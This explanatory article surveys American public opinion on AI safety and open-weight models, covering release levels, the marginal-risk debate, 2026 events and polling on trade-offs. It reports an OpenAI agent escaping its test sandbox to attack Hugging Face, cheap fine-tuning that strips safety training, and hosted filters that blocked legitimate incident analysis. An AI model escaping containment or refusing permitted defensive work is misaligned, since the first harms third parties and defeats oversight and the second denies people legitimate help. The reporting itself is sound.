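# Public Opinion on AI Safety and AI Openness

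## What do safety and openness mean in this debate?

Public opinion on AI safety and openness concerns how people outside the AI field weigh limits on AI against access to it. Pollsters, political scientists and AI companies gather the evidence, mostly in the United States, through surveys, discussion panels, experiments and records of what users do. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By late 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them. Some people who work on AI safety nevertheless suspect that everyday users see a handy product and do not yet see what is at stake. Testing that hypothesis requires care with words, because "openness" and "safety" each have several meanings in this debate.

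### Kinds of openness

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions or trillions of them until the system can predict and generate text, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained in July 2026. People who use a model through an app don't receive its weights. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and this is what specialists usually mean by openness. An ordinary person may still be unable to run such a model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They fill 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each, far more memory than a home computer has.

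People outside the field can reasonably mean other things by "open." ChatGPT is open in the sense that almost anyone can make an account, though OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models on its own servers. A chatbot can also be open in the sense that its developer has set few limits on its answers, so it will write a gory story or discuss drug doses. And a model can be open in the sense that outsiders know what data and code went into it.

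Public knowledge of the recipe comes closest to the older idea of open source. An open-source model has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, and stricter definitions also require the code and training data. Journalists and companies use the label much more loosely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Fully open models do exist, and Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, among them.

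A developer can offer one kind of openness and withhold another. In April 2026, Anthropic published a long account of the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. In July, Moonshot was preparing to release the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, but it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

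Bengio and colleagues sort the ways of sharing a model into seven levels. Several involve an API, which lets other software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a particular job.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model to itself | Flamingo (Google) |
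| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or interface | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download everything, within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
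| Fully open | Download, use, change and share everything | OLMo (Ai2), from Lambert |

Specialists call the first four levels closed. The scale measures what a developer releases. It doesn't measure how many people may use a service or what the service will refuse to answer. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected partners through an API, so it is in the same row as ordinary Claude models that anyone with a credit card can use.

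### Kinds of restriction

Some restrictions apply to a model's release, as when a developer keeps the weights private or a government bars companies from publishing them. Others apply to its answers, as when a company screens questions for signs of hacking or weapons work and sets its chatbot to refuse. A developer or government can also limit who may use a model by vetting customers. The common term "restricted release" covers both giving a model only to selected users and offering it only through a service that the developer can monitor and withdraw. A pause, or a compulsory wait between generations of models, restricts the pace of development. Survey questions about pace differ from questions about the other restrictions because a slower pace takes nothing away from people who are happy with the chatbot they have.

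A person or organization can support one of these restrictions and oppose another. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, describes how its staff responded to a break-in that July. They first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Although Hugging Face earns its money from open models and filters had just blocked its work, the disclosure includes the sentence "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company accepts limits on answers in commercial services but opposes limits on releasing weights. A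 poll question about whether AI needs "more restrictions" would not capture that difference.

### The argument over released weights

The safety case against releasing weights starts from the fact that nobody can take them back. Bengio and colleagues explain that deleting a model from a hosting site will stop many casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere and a determined person can find one. The developer also can't make anyone install a fix, whereas a company that runs a closed model can correct it for every user at once and close the account of someone who misuses it.

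People can also remove the safeguards on downloaded models cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, using less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. These models are now old, and developers have looked for sturdier methods. The most promising is to remove dangerous material before training, which leaves less for a misuser to recover. By a measure that Bengio and colleagues cite, this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. Closed models have a weaker form of the same problem. Zhan and colleagues stripped the protections from one through its developer's own fine-tuning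 service.

Defenders of open weights worry more about who controls AI. Three providers handle about 88 percent of the AI traffic that American businesses send through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author has an interest in the point because he works at Reflection, a company that develops open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing such concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Open models also have more modest benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to anyone, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model to it even if no company would profit from building one for them.

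The case for openness also rests on outside inspection. Anyone can probe a downloaded model for flaws, whereas researchers who study a closed one depend on its owner's permission. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, who researches computer security at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people working on defence, but that academics studying attacks have a much harder time getting it. Weights alone let outsiders test how a model behaves but don't reveal what its developer trained it on. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, advises organisations to be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

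Much of the disagreement is about what policy analysts call marginal risk, the danger a new release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed. Marginal risk is a sensible standard, but small increases add up. If ten releases each raised some danger by 5 percent over the one before, each increase would look tolerable, but the total increase would be 63 percent.

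The question is harder because closed models are losing their lead. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and by September Mozilla put the average gap at about four months. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers can achieve much when capable models are freely available from elsewhere. This is a serious objection to rules meant to keep a capability from the public permanently, but it has less force against rules meant to delay its spread, because a few months may be enough to fix a lot of software. The small gap also means that people's worries about the strongest closed models will soon apply to open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

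### What happened in 2026

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would release Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the next day that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that Anthropic warned it might power cyberattacks if software makers could not test their products against it first. The announcement page for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme that distributed the model, names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Only two months later, on June 9, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

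The break-in at Hugging Face became public on July 16, when the company knew only that an AI agent, a program that carries out long series of actions on its own, had got into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. Cameron (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that during a security test the agent found an unknown flaw in the environment meant to confine it, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face from there. The agent was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, and on an unreleased OpenAI model, so no rule about downloadable weights would have stopped the attack.

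Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17. On the company's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but trailed Claude Fable 5, which placed it among the strongest models in the world. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Moonshot released the model's weights on July 27, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The Trump administration has also considered putting Chinese developers of open models on a trade blacklist, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, and more than 20 companies have signed a letter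 against "premature restrictions".

### What a poll can measure

Suppose a woman in Ohio tells a pollster that AI worries her a great deal, which is a measure of concern. Earlier in the interview, she did not think of AI when asked to name the country's biggest problems, so its salience for her, or how readily it comes to mind without prompting, is low. Given a list of problems, she ranks AI well below prices and health care, and that ranking is its issue priority. She favours a law requiring tests before release, which is a policy preference. She also uses a chatbot most evenings to help her son with algebra, which is behaviour. These are all consistent with one another, but they don't show whether she understands what an open-weight model is.

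Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, similarly separate what people think about something, how they feel about it and how they act. They found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI concern the first, people's knowledge and beliefs. Researchers who want to learn about behaviour often turn to revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they do, but this inference can be wrong. The woman in Ohio may use the chatbot because she likes it, or because the school now sets homework on the assumption that she has one.

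Poll results depend as much on who answers as on what the pollster asks. A probability panel recruits by random sampling from the whole population, for instance by drawing home addresses and inviting someone at each. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom answer online surveys for small payments. The pollster then weights their answers, so that if too few older men took part, each one who did counts for more. Weighting corrects imbalances in traits the pollster measured, such as age and education, but does not reliably correct others. This matters for polls about AI because people who take online surveys for money are probably more at ease with technology than other people. Probability panels can also be skewed, because many of the people they invite decline.

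A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in who gets sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95 percent margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people evenly split, that is 3.1 percentage points. Among 100 daily AI users within the same sample, it is nearly 10 points, so a modest difference between heavy users and everyone else can easily be due to chance. For an opt-in panel, the formula also assumes that weighting has made the volunteers behave like a random sample.

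A poll's margin of error doesn't account for people who never answered or for the effect of the question's wording. "Should companies be free to share their AI models with everyone?" and "Should companies be allowed to release AI models that nobody can ever recall?" both describe open weights, but they could get different answers. Even asking a million people each question might not show which answer to believe.

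## What does the public say about open AI models?

Few polls have asked Americans about open models. In the clearest one, from September 2023, YouGov asked 1,118 voters online about "open sourcing" powerful AI. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47 percent opposed it, 23 percent supported it, and 30 percent took neither side.

The AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the poll, is a think tank that argues for regulating AI. AI Impacts, a research group, calls it a "pro-caution advocacy organization". YouGov conducted the interviews, but the institute chose the wording. The institute explained in a note that it left out the word "weights" because most people would not know it, and that it accepted a slight loss of precision. The loss was probably larger than that, because "open" has several meanings. A voter who had never heard of weights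 would understand "powerful" but would have to guess what "open sourcing" a model involved.

In the same poll, 30 percent of voters were undecided about open sourcing. When asked about AI's risks, 71 percent said that they outweigh its potential benefits and 29 percent took the opposite view. Those figures add up to 100 percent, so that question presumably had no undecided option, unlike the one about open sourcing.

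The institute returned to the subject in July 2024 with a poll of nearly 1,000 people, which Politico reported in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024). JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had argued that open-source AI would counter political bias in the big companies' models. Only 31 percent agreed with him, apparently counting Trump voters alone. Asked to choose, respondents preferred more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition to less secure ones that might protect free speech, by 43 points. This result can't support Robertson's conclusion that few people share the free-speech case for open models, because the question tied openness to weak security and an advantage for China. It gave no option to people who liked open models and doubted that they were less secure.

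No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 2023 question, though a poll about Chinese AI may have touched on it. The AI Policy Institute still polls often, but its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters didn't ask about open weights. The survey's 35 questions, listed in full in *AI Toplines* (2026), included ones on data centers, whistleblowers and an "off switch".

This gap matters because much has happened since YouGov did its interviews, when Meta's Llama 2 was less than two months old and no downloadable model came close to the best closed ones. Nobody knows how people reacted when Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online in July 2026, or whether the attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent that same month made them warier of open models, closed ones or both. There is also no poll that compares the options developers really have: giving a model to selected partners, selling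 access to it, or posting its weights. All the evidence comes from Americans, so it is even less clear how people elsewhere would answer.

### Nearby questions

In the poll question that comes closest to a running series, respondents must choose between keeping AI from hostile countries and letting developers innovate. The AI Policy Institute published versions of it in *AIPI Toplines* (2025), in the June 2026 toplines and in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026).

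| Poll | Sample | Security option | Innovation option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 19–21, 2025 | 1,228 respondents | Keep powerful AI models from America's enemies | Give developers freedom to innovate and bring the public AI's benefits | 52% to 27%, 21% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Keep powerful AI technology from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage | Same as in 2025 | 71% to 17%, 12% unsure |
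| AI Policy Institute, June 18, 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | Keep powerful AI from adversaries | Accelerate innovation | About two-thirds to 21% |

The 19-point shift toward security between the first two rows may be partly real, but the institute had also changed the sample from respondents in general to likely voters and added "strategic advantage" to one side of the scale. That addition makes it less clear what the answer means for open models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan treats openness as a strategic priority. A voter who thinks America stays ahead by releasing its models openly could reasonably choose the security option.

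Questions about exports are more directly relevant to open models. In January 2025, 63 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries, and 15 percent did not. In June 2026, 64 percent supported controls on sharing AI software and hardware with countries such as China and Russia, and 16 percent opposed them. Posting a model's weights on a public website shares them with China and Russia. Taken literally, then, these majorities oppose American companies releasing powerful open-weight models, though it is doubtful that many respondents meant this. The 2025 question included the objection that an export ban might threaten open-source models, but only near the end of a list of objections, and the 2026 question omitted it.

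The survey company Verasight asked about the release of AI systems, though not about weights. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), based on interviews with 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, shows 81 percent in favour of letting the federal government stop a company from releasing an AI system that turns out to be risky. (The company's summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), gives 80 percent because of rounding.) No client paid for the survey, which is a point in its favour. Verasight recruits some panel members by random sampling of addresses and phone numbers and others through targeted online advertising or similar methods, so its panel is only partly a probability panel.

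It is hard to say how much of the 81 percent support applies to open weights, since a "release" could just as well be a new app. The question also asked people to suppose that somebody had already found a risk, without saying who or how large, and few people would want to release a product after such a finding. It gave them no option to say they were unsure. When the AI Policy Institute asked a plainer question that month and included that option, 65 percent wanted compulsory government review before release, 22 percent wanted voluntary review and 14 percent didn't know.

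Another item in the Verasight survey helps interpret the 81 percent. Verasight described a bill that would make AI companies hand half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random half of the sample that Senator Bernie Sanders wrote it. About two-thirds of each group supported the bill. It seems more likely that a brief description of almost any measure to rein in AI companies would get a majority in this format than that respondents had thought hard about public ownership. The same general support for reining in AI companies probably explains some of the support for blocking a risky release.

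Other questions concern powers that a developer gives up when it releases weights. In the June poll, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". No developer can guarantee one for a model that strangers have copied to their own machines. True support is likely to be lower than 86 percent, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, particularly when disagreeing sounds reckless. The AI Policy Institute also asked about leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users, which is roughly what many defenders of open weights want. Only 8 percent chose that approach, while 78 percent chose compulsory safeguards. But the pollster labelled the first option "No regulation", which may have put off some people who would rather punish criminals than restrict software.

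A developer that keeps its weights private can also refuse customers. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, summarizes a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults conducted on February 25, 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military uses of AI. In the survey, 53 percent would let companies bar uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 percent would make them give the military full access. Once a company has published its weights, it can forbid those uses in a licence but can't cut anybody off. The 53 percent therefore support a form of control that open release gives up, although the survey didn't frame the question that way.

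Many people would also keep tight limits on what a chatbot may answer. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 adult citizens in early April what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. Seven percent would allow instructions for making weapons and 76 percent would not. Fifty-four percent would also forbid medical information that stops short of a diagnosis, and 45 percent would forbid personalised legal advice. Opinion was close to evenly split only on investment advice, with 39 percent for allowing it and 34 percent against. These answers suggest that few people want open models if "open" means unfiltered. However, many Americans do ask chatbots about their health, so it is unclear how literally to take these answers.

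### People who chose to answer

People who volunteer their views on open models are much more favourable than voters in general. Before the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration decided in 2024 not to recommend limits on open weights, it invited public comments and received 332. Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* ran all of them through two AI models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, and both estimated that about 80 percent broadly favoured open models. The post suggests 70 percent is closer, but its writer didn't check by hand and had submitted a comment too. Even so, an error large enough to reverse the result is unlikely. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one among the commenters, whereas voters had opposed open sourcing by roughly two to one.

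Supporters of open models range from the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers to the American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions, and nearly all the organisations that did were AI safety nonprofits. Many supporters said developers should keep their best models closed at first and open them, or similar ones, after a delay. No poll of the public has included this option.

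But people who file comments with a telecommunications agency are self-selected. They have to know that the agency is asking, understand a question about model weights and care enough to write, which rules out most of the people YouGov surveyed. The comments are good evidence of which organisations will fight over a rule on open weights and what they will argue, but very little evidence of what share of the country agrees.

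Hobbyists are a second group with strong views. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a University of Texas study, covers 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum where people discuss running models on their own computers. The forum is the largest hobbyist community that researchers have examined closely. Software sorted the posts by topic, and one researcher then coded a sample of 134 heavily discussed posts for recurring themes.

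Even this forum's members disagree on what openness means. Some, whom the researchers call purists, want everything needed to rebuild a model, including its training data. Other purists apply old software licences literally and conclude that a developer need only provide the code that runs the weights, not the weights themselves. Pragmatists are impatient with both groups and care about what a release lets them do. Since nobody can afford to retrain a large model at home, they would rather have the finished weights than the materials needed to rebuild them. One pragmatist thought members could be "a bit more grateful" to Meta for what it had given away.

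The benefits they describe are mostly practical. A model on their own machine doesn't change when a company updates it, and a therapist can use one without sending notes to an outside server. One member calculated that a large batch of text cost $20 in electricity to process at home and would have cost $400 through the cheapest commercial service. Members also resent "paternalistic" filters and use models without them for horror stories and erotic role-play. Their complaints about open models are that they are tedious to install and that commercial services are often better and cheaper for heavy work. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) similarly attributes this year's growth in open AI to lower costs, a narrower performance gap and a wish for control.

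Forum members and the general public disagree sharply about safety. Forum members see little danger in letting anyone modify a model, because they think bad actors will find a way regardless. Some argue that a ban would send people to black-market copies, which might carry malicious code. They objected to a Californian bill that would have required a "kill switch", correctly arguing that nobody can build one into a model that others download, but 86 percent of likely voters said they wanted that feature. Lee and colleagues stopped collecting posts in January 2025, when models were much weaker, so members may have become more cautious since then. The researchers also picked threads with many comments, which tend to be the ones where people are arguing.

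It would be odd to expect voters to have a settled view of open models when specialists still disagree about the purpose of openness. At a workshop for invited researchers, advocates and officials, Smith and colleagues found that participants disagreed about whether openness is a goal in itself or only a means to other goals, whether it should be compulsory or conditional, and whether it is enough without rules on how people use the models.

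More volunteers would not solve the problem of self-selection. Suppose a broadcaster put a poll about open models on its website and 5,000 people answered, more than four times as many as YouGov interviewed in 2023. The usual formula would give a small margin of error, 1.4 points, but the result would describe only people who came across the poll and chose to answer it.

### Do voters have a settled view?

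Most of the evidence suggests that the public doesn't have settled views on open weights. People with settled views would know roughly what open weights are, and would give much the same answer if a pollster changed the wording or asked again a few months later. No survey has tested all three, but there is some evidence on each.

The public knows little about open models. Only 31 percent of people in the June Verasight survey had heard of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models had been in the news for a year and a half. Among those who knew of at least one AI tool, 3 percent had used DeepSeek in the previous month, most of them probably through its app rather than by downloading weights. Familiarity with the closed companies is also uneven. *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026), by the climate advocacy group Climate Power, reports a December online survey of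 4,655 people in which 79 percent had not heard enough about Anthropic to rate it and 35 percent had not heard enough about OpenAI.

People often say they don't know enough to answer when a poll gives them that option. Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, and 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Asked who should have the final say in such disputes generally, 49 percent chose the government, 15 percent chose the companies and 35 percent were unsure. The respondents who had no opinion or were unsure had all supported or opposed federal power to block a release a few questions earlier.

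Wording also seems to matter a lot. In the July 2024 poll that Robertson reported, respondents preferred keeping Americans safe from AI to keeping ahead of China by 15 points. But they preferred protecting against China by 43 points when the alternative was a less secure model that might protect free speech. These results are compatible because the two questions asked people to give up different things. A result about openness therefore depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers, and a pollster could as easily offer an unpopular one. Dreksler and colleagues give the same general warning about framing in their overview of AI polling.

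Still, in every poll here that mentions adversaries, weapons or dangerous releases, respondents favor caution by a comfortable margin, and party makes little difference. In June 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans prioritized keeping AI from America's enemies. Random answers would not produce such consistent results. The most likely explanation is that most voters have no existing opinion about open weights but believe fairly firmly that dangerous things should be kept out of dangerous hands, and they apply that belief when a question describes open models as dangerous. A politician who proposed restricting powerful open models on security grounds would probably start with majority support.

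The majority might not last, because voters also distrust AI companies, which could lead them to favour openness. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 68 percent thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31 percent thought they were acting out of self-interest. In 2026 Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed. Only 9 percent thought these were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Defenders of open models have voiced the same suspicion for years. The two results do not measure a trend, because Verasight offered more answers than YouGov had, including "not sure".

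No published poll seems to ask whether a handful of companies should control the most powerful models or whether those models should be released openly. A pollster could put that question to a random half of a sample and ask the other half about models that can't be withdrawn once released. If both halves gave similar answers, and gave them again a month later, it would be fair to say that the public had a settled opinion.

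## What do people choose when safety has a cost?

Nearly everyone favours safe AI when they don't have to give anything up for it. Pollsters learn more by asking about trade-offs, and they have asked Americans whether they would accept slower development, ground lost to China, legal risk for companies, or less American control over AI in exchange for safety. Most Americans readily accept slower development, but they are almost evenly divided over giving up national control.

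### Slower development

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey published on September 30, found that 86 percent of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 percent opposed it. When Quinnipiac asked about "guardrails" without mentioning any downside, 91 percent called them important, so the mention of a slowdown seems to have put off very few people. In the same survey, 81 percent considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14 percent chose innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

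But slower development is a cost only to people who want AI to develop quickly, and few do. In late September the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, questioned a probability panel of 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. To the 64 percent, "even if it slows down AI development" describes a second benefit. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents must have been accepting a real cost, though. Even if everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast supports the standards, about 22 of the 86 points have to come from people who are content with the pace or have no view of it. (The two polls had different respondents, so that figure is rough.)

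Opinion on the pace of AI may not have moved much during 2026. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face, the release of Kimi K3 and a call from Anthropic's chief executive for the leading companies to slow down together all came between that poll and the AP-NORC poll. The two polls can't rule out that these events changed opinion, because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 percent. Some of the people who would have told Pew they weren't sure probably told AP-NORC that the pace was about right, which could hide a real change in either direction.

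More Americans want AI development to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four views of what American AI companies should do, 47 percent of respondents chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also reports as its main finding that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

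Politico's September poll found more support for a pause. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48 percent of the more than 2,000 adults polled agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause development outright. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 percent wanted a pause and 28 percent wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. Trump voters split 44 to 40. Politico's 48 percent is most likely higher than Quinnipiac's 30 because Politico apparently offered no middle option, so people who wanted companies to go more carefully had to choose between "pause" and "continue", and "pause" is closer to their view.

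The questions also don't specify how much slower AI development would be. Two respondents can give Quinnipiac the same answer even if one pictures a three-month wait for the next chatbot and the other pictures a ten-year wait for a cancer drug.

### Falling behind China

President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Results vary more across polls that mention this drawback than across polls about pace alone.

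*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks of AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll is solid because a Democratic and a Republican firm ran it together, drew 1,001 names at random from a national file of registered voters, and reached most of them by phone. The question is weaker because few people would reject a "careful" approach, and the choice as Balara describes it doesn't specify that a careful country would lose its lead.

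Change Research, a polling company, came closer to stating what might be lost. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might let China take the lead, and most still preferred the rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) does not give the size of this majority. It reports that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, but the share in favour could be well under half. A survey a year earlier found that majorities in both parties preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Most voters in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China down.

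Gallup also found majority support for both safety rules and American leadership in AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent of adults would maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent would develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Yet 79 percent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. These views are consistent if people think the United States can keep its lead under the rules, but Gallup did not ask what they would choose if it couldn't. The 80 percent figure probably also overstates support for safety rules, because "maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist and that somebody wants to remove them. The question also combined safety with data security, so the figure includes people who mainly worry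 about companies leaking their personal data.

Politico's September poll is the exception. Respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and Trump's voters cared most about keeping the lead (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Most people in the same poll thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so complacency alone cannot explain the split.

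We can't be sure why Politico found a split and Change Research found a majority. Politico interviewed adults, while Change Research interviewed registered voters. The five months between the polls may matter more, because by September the president was publicly making the argument about China, and Republican voters had more reason to treat it as their party's position. Change Research also asked about "stricter" rules, which sound compatible with a good deal of progress, while Politico asked about slowing down.

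When people simply rate goals, competing with China ranks fairly low. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. It seems that most Americans rank safety above beating China, but that a question that plainly states what would be lost can split the public almost evenly.

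What respondents would give up for safety also depends on where they live. The United States could lose its lead in AI. In Britain or the European Union, the same question would be about something else, perhaps dependence on American companies, so the American results are a poor guide to what people there would choose.

### Liability, money and national control

The most deliberate attempt to measure what people would give up for safety comes from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit that says it takes money from philanthropists but not corporations. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom between January 29 and February 4, 2026. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reported the results in March.

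Fathom's *AI Governance* reports on a survey with three stages. Respondents first rated the importance of twenty principles for a good future with AI, such as children's safety and accountability for harm. They then rated principles again with a downside included, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Last, they chose between principles that might conflict. According to the report, the downsides in the second stage hardly mattered. 87 percent still rated accountability as important, and 86 percent said the same of verifying that systems are safe even if this slows innovation.

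That result is less impressive than it looks, because companies would bear the liability, not the respondents. About three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and many of them probably see a lawsuit against such a company as justice. Companies may pass legal costs on to customers, but respondents had to work that out for themselves. Rating principles by importance also requires no trade-offs, since someone can call all twenty very important without ranking them.

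Agreement fell when the third stage made respondents choose between options. Asked whether countries should coordinate on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work) or whether the United States should keep full control of its own course, respondents chose coordination by only 49 to 41 percent. They preferred publicly owned AI infrastructure to private companies by 50 to 37 percent, and shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53 to 35 percent. Axios reports a sharper drop on another version of the first question, in which support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when cooperation required the United States to cede control.

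Of these trade-offs, Americans most clearly resist losing national control. Fathom says more broadly that people want safeguards "but not at the cost of speed, control, or American leadership". Its own figures don't support the part about speed, since 86 percent wanted verification even if it slowed innovation, and 83 percent supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. Support for a slowdown fell to about half when the question said that countries would have to coordinate it.

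Other pollsters have found the same weakness. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 2026, 80 percent would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but only 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 6 in 10 Democrats took one side and 6 in 10 Republicans the other, a much wider gap than on protecting the public. It also matters which countries are involved. When Gallup asked how America should develop AI, 42 percent preferred to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a smaller group of close allies, and only 14 percent alone. Gallup's question referred to "allies", a warmer term than "other countries", and asked about developing AI,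 which countries can do together without accepting limits.

This matters for policy because most serious proposals for slowing AI down involve agreements between governments, since a slowdown in one country would leave its rivals free to continue. A politician could win a majority for slowing AI down and then struggle to keep that majority when proposing a treaty.

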